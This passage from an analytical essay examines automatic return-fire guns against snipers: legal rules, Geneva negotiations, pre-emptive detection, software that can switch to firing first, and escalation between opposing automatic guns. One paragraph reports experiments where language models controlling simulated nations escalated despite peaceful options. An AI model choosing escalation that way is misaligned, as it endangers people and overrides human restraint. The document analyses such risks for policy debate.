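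These rules would still allow a gun that shoots down shells. They would ban automatic counter-fire against a sniper, no matter how many shots he had already fired, even if a human could veto the response. The Red Cross objects to weapons that strike when sensor data match a general "target profile", because the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The profile for counter-fire is very general, since it is just the source of a gunshot.

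A ban on automatically targeting people also applies on an empty desert road, where automatic counter-fire would do the least harm and might save soldiers. But under the ban, nobody has to rely on a commander's opinion that the road is empty, or on his successor to keep the gun switched off when the patrol reaches the next town.

The European Union has come closer to an official exception for automatic counter-fire. Its 2021 regulation establishing the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. Lawmakers specified that this does not prevent the fund from paying for early warning systems and countermeasures "for defensive purposes".

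A company that made counter-fire guns could argue that its product is a countermeasure for defensive purposes. Boomerang is fairly clearly an early warning system, and the gun would act on its warning. But "countermeasures" more naturally refers to devices such as jammers and interceptors, which stop a weapon from reaching its target. If the word covered any lethal weapon that an army described as defensive, the exclusion would apply to very little.

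The word "possibility" may leave a bigger gap. A gun that can switch between human approval and automatic fire offers the possibility of human control in one mode. The automatic mode would trigger a review under the Pentagon's directive, but the company might still receive its grant under a generous reading of the European text. The European rule is about spending, so a member state could still build the gun with its own money.

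### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been negotiating rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The convention's expert group met in early September 2026 to finish a list of elements for a possible agreement.

On the last day, American and Russian delegates pressed for changes for about 15 hours, according to Adevărul. The United Nations turned off its cameras, and civil society representatives had to leave the room. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, nearly double the number in many other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

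UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that delegates removed requirements from the draft that the weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. They also removed a provision on taking ethics into account. Both accounts rely on The Washington Post's reporting of a closed meeting, and neither the American nor the Russian government commented.

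The verification requirement would have mattered most for automatic fire against snipers. If a computer picks out a window and fires before anyone looks, no person has verified the target. A machine good enough to tell gunfire from hammering would probably contain AI, though a state might have argued that a simple locator is not AI.

Applied literally, the same requirement could also have stopped automatic defences against rockets, because nobody can verify a rocket in a third of a second. Governments that own such defences therefore had an understandable reason to want different wording, but they could have asked for an exception for intercepting incoming weapons and kept the protection for people. None of the reported changes did this, and none added an exception for weapons that return fire. Given Article 49, such an exception would have been odd in a text about the law of war.

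Adevărul noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to those the American delegation helped remove. Their removal may be a hint about the new directive, or it may only reflect a powerful state's usual reluctance to make its own policy an international obligation.

At a review conference in November 2026, the convention's members ordered work on an instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. They decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block any text. If the members restored human verification in a binding agreement, automatic fire at snipers would become unlawful for the states that joined. Those states would need a separate exception to keep their rocket defences.

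## How a return-fire system can come to fire first

An exception for return fire would be hard to keep narrow. An army can start with a gun that only returns fire and end up killing people who haven't attacked anyone, without anyone deciding to give up the original rule. This can happen if engineers set the gun to trigger earlier, commanders send it where somebody will shoot at it, several guns share one alarm, technicians change the software, or the enemy has a similar gun.

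### Finding the sniper before he shoots

Even the fastest return shot comes too late for the person the sniper aimed at. To save that person, somebody has to find the sniper before he fires.

In April 2007 DARPA, the agency behind Boomerang, invited companies to a meeting about C-Sniper, a system intended to find snipers before they fired. The *C-Sniper Proposer's Day Announcement* (2007) gives a key objective as to "determine where the shot may come from rather than where it came from". The system was meant to work day and night from a moving vehicle, point the vehicle's weapon at a suspected sniper and keep it on him while an operator decided whether to fire. DARPA planned to build it into Crosshairs, a system for locating gunmen who had already fired. A later DARPA summary, *C-Sniper*, gives the goal as a prototype fit for field tests and lists the programme as complete, but this does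 not show that soldiers ever used the system.

An American patent, Varga's (2016) *Anti-sniper targeting and detection system*, treats firing first and returning fire as stages of one process. The other stages include detecting a glint or a gun barrel, detecting the shot and tracking the bullet. An operator checks each suspect through a zoom camera and, if he thinks one is a threat, can make "a pre-emptive snipe at a sniper". An earlier application for the same invention, Scott, Varga and Hiett's (2013) *Anti-sniper targeting and detection system*, describes being ready to "snipe the sniper in advance". Varga hoped to deter people from even pointing a gun at the system's owners. He mostly left the decision to fire with a person, but he also mentioned a "fully autonomous (with manual override)" version. The patent does not show that anyone built the machine.

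The evidence is much weaker before a shot is fired. A shot at least shows that somebody has fired a gun, while a glint shows only that something reflective is facing the vehicle. Navy SBIR's *360 Degree Urban Sniper Warning System*, a company's research proposal to the US Navy, lists "non-target glints from a wide variety of sources" as a complication. Suppose a patrol passes 500 reflective objects, one of which is a sniper's telescopic sight. A detector that catches 90 percent of sights and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for sights would produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct.

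Supporters of early detection can reasonably answer that it gives people more time. If nobody has fired yet, the driver can stop before the corner and the operator can watch the suspect. *Pre-Shot Sniper Detection in Urban Environments*, a US Department of Homeland Security request for a detector that police could use, presented early warning as a way to dissuade or prevent an attack. The rules of engagement also let the operator shoot first if he sees a man aiming at the patrol.

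That answer depends on keeping the operator. The argument for removing him is that a three-second delay might result in a death. This argument is stronger for a machine that fires first than for one that returns fire, because a faster gun could save the first victim.

### Sending a robot to draw fire

A commander can also get more return fire from a machine without changing it, by sending it where people will shoot at it.

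There is no well-documented case of an army using an armed robot as bait, but some supporters of armed robots have come close to arguing for it. The SWORDS operator who said that the robot would like you to shoot at it was treating an attack on the robot as a useful way to identify a target. Singer's robot, which enters a room first and shoots only at people who shoot at it, would also identify targets by being attacked. An enemy can exploit the rule of returning fire too. Defense Industry Daily warned that gunmen might learn to fire a potshot with a homeowner's child in front of them in the window.

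Because the gunman always fires first, the commander's influence on the number of shootings is easy to underestimate. If people shoot at a robot on 2 percent of its trips down a certain street, one trip a day leads to a shooting about every 50 days, and ten trips a day to one about every five days. The robot follows the same rule in both cases. If soldiers made the trips, the extra patrols would mean more casualties, which limits how many the commander orders.

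Altmann and Sauer (2017) make a similar point about governments in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, arguing that unmanned weapons reduce the political risk of using force. Both men belong to ICRAC, which wants limits on military robots. They quote Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, who said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" in other countries.

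An army could fairly object to the word "bait". Patrols have always drawn fire, a gunman can leave the robot alone, and an enemy combatant does not gain legal protection because somebody tempted him to shoot. The objection is convincing if the robot has another reason to be in the street, such as checking for bombs before a convoy arrives. But if the commander would not have sent the robot had he known that nobody would shoot at it, he sent it to start a gunfight.

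Gordon Johnson expected the enemy to stop attacking once gunmen realised that they were dying only to destroy machines. If experienced fighters did learn to leave the robots alone, the remaining fire would come mainly from beginners and frightened householders, the people an army has least reason to kill.

### One alarm, several guns

Crosshairs, the system that was to include C-Sniper, let vehicles share what they detected. Miles's *New threat detection, countermeasure program introduced* describes a test in northern Alabama where Crosshairs faced gunshots, machine-gun fire and rocket-propelled grenades, often all at once. The vehicle under fire sent the shooter's location to a second vehicle, whose weapon automatically turned towards him. Karen Wood, who had also supervised Boomerang, said that if her own vehicle was busy protecting itself, the others "can do the retaliatory fire".

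Miles described automatic aiming but did not suggest that the second gun would also fire by itself. If it did, it would be using another vehicle's data to shoot at somebody who had not attacked it. Varga's patent includes a more ambitious version, in which several systems divide up the targets and return fire almost simultaneously.

Defending another vehicle is as legitimate as defending one's own, so the distance is not a problem in itself, but the delay is. If the second vehicle needs a minute to reach a place with a view of the window, and gunmen stay for 15 seconds on average, the earlier model predicts that fewer than 2 percent of them will still be there. A gun that kept the location as a target would nearly always fire at an empty room or at someone other than the gunman. Sharing locations also multiplies mistakes, because a false alarm that would have set off one gun can set off four,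 each with different people in its line of fire.

Shared data can also prevent mistakes. At Aberdeen, ten sensors together were more accurate than a single helmet could be, and a second vehicle may have a clear view of a window that the first can hardly see. An army could keep these advantages by sharing the shooter's location without sharing permission to fire. Each gun would need its own evidence that the attack was still under way, and the shared location would expire after a few seconds. This would make the network less useful for retaliation, but it would still help crews find cover and know where to look.

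### A setting that outsiders cannot see

Software restricts the gun to returning fire. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be "little more than a checkbox to be clicked on a graphical user interface". Whoever can change that setting can also make the gun fire in response to a glint or a person crossing a line, instead of a gunshot.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists both manual and autonomous firing among the turret's features. Jungsuk Park, an engineer at the manufacturer, DoDAAM, has said that the original version could fire automatically, but that all the customers asked for safeguards because they were afraid the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password and then give the order to fire. Park also said that automatic firing had posed no technical problem, so DoDAAM could presumably restore it.

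Another example is Bullfrog, a machine-gun mount that automatically detects, tracks and aims at drones. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reported that the Marines had chosen it for their air defences. It can also track people, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). An operator approves its fire. The manufacturer relies on software protections to prevent fully autonomous attacks, but a later version of the software could remove those protections.

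A gun that has only microphones is harder to switch to firing first, because it cannot detect someone who makes no sound. A camera would make return fire safer by helping the operator tell a sniper from a policeman, but it also makes the switch easier, because it lets the gun track people who have not fired.

An inspector would have trouble telling whether a gun is programmed only to return fire or also to fire first. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons can look identical from outside, and that no state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software. Even if one did, its technicians could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

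One proposal is to check compliance after the fact. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and the commands passed between it and its operator. If other states suspected a violation, they could ask the owner to hand encrypted records to an international organisation. The records could show that a gun had fired without a command, but not whether an operator had looked at the picture before pressing the button. They also would not reveal an automatic mode that an army was saving for a war. A state with something to hide might claim that the box had been destroyed in the fighting.

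Outsiders can't verify what orders soldiers have received either, as supporters could point out, but an army that wants its soldiers to shoot first has to tell thousands of people, some of whom may object or talk to a reporter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts soldiers' ability to refuse unethical orders among the natural brakes on conflict. But an army could change the rule in all its automatic guns with the help of a few technicians.

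### Two guns and a hammer

The risk is different when both sides have automatic counter-fire. In a hypothetical case, two hostile armies have such guns 400 metres apart across a border. Somebody beside the eastern gun hits a metal post with a hammer, and the western gun reacts to the sound, as REDOWL did to struck metal in Washington. The delays are the same as in the earlier timeline.

| Seconds after the hammer blow | Event |
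|---|---|
| 1.2 | The sound reaches the western gun |
| 3.3 | The western gun has turned, and fires |
| 3.8 | Its bullets arrive |
| 4.5 | The sound of its muzzle blast reaches the eastern gun |
| 6.6 | The eastern gun has turned, and fires |
| 7.8 | The western gun detects this and fires again |
| 9.1 | The eastern gun fires again |

The guns are now pointing at each other, so they no longer lose time turning, and one or the other fires every 1.3 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds from the first burst to understand what is happening and switch his gun off, the guns will have fired seven bursts by then.

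Both guns have followed their rule. The eastern one really was under attack, and the western one recorded a shot from the east. If a sentry has died, each government can sincerely claim the other side fired first.

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised actions, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state does not anticipate that its actions will make a conflict worse. SIPRI was discussing nuclear war, but both terms fit this example. The first burst is accidental, and the second is inadvertent because the eastern army wanted its gun to return fire but did not foresee that the incoming fire might be a mistake. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that such errors are especially likely to escalate a conflict when the other side thinks they are deliberate.

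Altmann and Sauer describe much the same sequence between swarms of armed drones, where the software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. They argue that nobody could test beforehand how two opposing swarms would interact. They also cite civilian programs that reacted to each other in unexpected ways. In 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The year before, high-speed trading programs helped to crash share prices in New York, until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. No authority can impose circuit breakers on two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can on everyone who trades there.

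During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks because of sunlight reflected off clouds or, in one case, a training tape. Bombers would have taken hours to arrive and missiles 10 to 30 minutes, so people had time to check the reports and find the mistakes. In the border example, they would have only the 3.3 seconds between the first burst and the second.

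More software might not calm the governments afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and chose national policies rather than firing guns, so the experiments are only weak evidence about a border incident today.

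Altmann and Sauer concede that this kind of escalation would not occur against an opponent without such weapons. A sniper in Baghdad does not return fire automatically, so the objection hardly applies to the war that inspired the proposal, though it does apply to places like the Korean border. Human sentries can also start a gunfight by mistake.

Simple restrictions could shorten the exchange. A locator that responds only to the crack of a passing bullet would ignore the hammer. If each gun had to wait for a person's approval after its first burst, the fight would end after two bursts. But an army that expects a real assault may reject the approval rule, because its gun would stop firing when the soldiers behind it were in the most danger.

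### Singer's slippery slope

Singer saw automatic counter-fire as one in a series of exceptions. Officers had told him they disliked taking humans out of the loop but needed an exception for robots that lost their radio link. The need for fast return fire then seemed to justify another. He argued that each exception pushes an army further from an absolute rule and down "a slippery slope". John Tirpak, the editor of Air Force Magazine, told him this might happen because people will trust the machines once they have a record of finding the right targets.

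Someone who accepts one exception does not always have to accept the next. An army can let a machine destroy a mortar shell because a shell is not a person and there may be no time for anyone to decide. A sniper is a person, so the first reason does not apply.

Some reasons for automatic return fire also support firing first. The argument from speed, for example, applies just as well before the sniper has fired. An army that wants to limit its machines to return fire needs another reason, such as the sniper's responsibility for attacking first. If it relied on that reason from the beginning, it could consistently refuse to let its machines fire first, but it would still have to explain why they may act without a person.

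Singer's claim can also be read as a prediction about what armies will do, which can be checked against history. Ships have had automatic defences since the 1980s, and at least 30 countries have defences with supervised automatic modes. Altmann and Sauer described these systems in 2017 as stationary or fixed to ships and trailers, aimed at inanimate targets, and limited to performing set actions for short periods. About four decades later, published descriptions of guns for use against people still usually include a person who fires them. DoDAAM's customers asked for more human control, and when the Pentagon widened its exemption for defensive weapons in 2023, it still excluded weapons that target people.

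Militaries have long shot down missiles automatically, but there is no confirmed use of automatic counter-fire against snipers. This is fairly good evidence that the first does not readily lead to the second. It is not conclusive, because an army could keep an automatic mode secret, as the dispute over Samsung's sentry robot showed.

The recent spread of guns against drones gives Singer more support. The US Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog counter-drone gun, according to Military Times. Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, reported a contract to supply it to the armed forces of both countries. Roaten, in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, reported a $1.5 million order to fit it to American combat vehicles for tests against drones. On 5 October a Ukrainian air force spokesman said that robotic machine-gun turrets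 had shot down jet-powered Russian drones, according to *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones*. Newdick (2026), in *Beretta’s New Counter-Drone System Packs Eight Benelli M4 Shotguns*, described an Italian shotgun turret that tracks drones with AI and that a person operates remotely.

Armies are buying these guns to shoot at drones, so the ban on automatically targeting people is intact, but breaking it would now take little work. A ship's missile defence can't be used to patrol a street, but Bullfrog weighs 300 pounds without ammunition, carries an ordinary machine gun, and can kill a drone for as little as $10, according to its manufacturer. An army that wanted automatic counter-fire in 2007 would have had to develop a new weapon, whereas now it could probably add a shooter locator to one it already owned.

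The trust Tirpak describes is a particular danger here. Officers who have watched a gun work every night and destroy hundreds of drones may trust it to tell a sniper from a policeman, even though its good record of recognising drones is no evidence that it can.

Competition could also weaken the rule. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. But he added that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". An army in that position might give up human approval for fear of losing, even if it had never made an exception before.

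### Limits that could keep return fire from spreading

Some of the limits on missile defences, such as keeping the weapon in a fixed place, would also help with counter-fire. A commander cannot drive a gun into a hostile street to draw fire if it is bolted to the wall of a base, and officers can learn which noises are normal there and keep civilians away. But a fixed gun cannot protect a patrol away from the base, and it has much less of an advantage if the base is in the middle of a city.

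Another safeguard is to switch on automatic fire only for short periods. The 100 vehicles in the earlier example could together produce a false alarm every day. If each used automatic fire for only ten minutes a day, on a road that officers had just checked, a false alarm would occur during those periods about once every 60 days. The system could also discard a shot's location after five seconds. This would leave the automatic gun in the earlier timeline enough time to fire, but would stop a second vehicle from firing at the same window a minute later.

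Records of every trigger would help investigators. They should include the sound or picture that set the gun off, the software version, and the name of the person who switched on the automatic mode. In the border example, investigators might find the hammer blow in the two armies' combined records if both governments shared them, but only after people had been shot.

A ban on human targets is stronger, and engineers can build part of it into the gun's mechanism. Crosshairs had a physical limit of this kind. Wood's team chose to protect vehicles from grenades with a device that shoots straight down from the roof and hits the grenade inches away, because spraying shrapnel might kill innocent people. A gun meant only for drones could have a metal stop that kept its barrel at least ten degrees above the horizontal. A man at a third-floor window 400 metres away is only about one degree up, so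 no software update would let the gun aim at him. An inspector could check the stop by looking at it. The army could no longer hit low-flying drones, and the gun could still aim at somebody on a nearby roof.

The last limit is human release, which requires a person to press a switch before each burst. If the switch is part of the trigger circuit, a software update cannot replace it. The operator can then refuse to fire at a glint, at an old location reported by another vehicle, or in response to a hammer blow, though he may still trust the machine when he shouldn't.

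Requiring a person to approve each shot and banning human targets would do the most to prevent a return-fire gun from firing first, but either rule would also prohibit automatic counter-fire against snipers. Restricting the gun to fixed sites, activating it only for short periods and keeping records would still allow automatic counter-fire, but these measures depend on officers following them under pressure.
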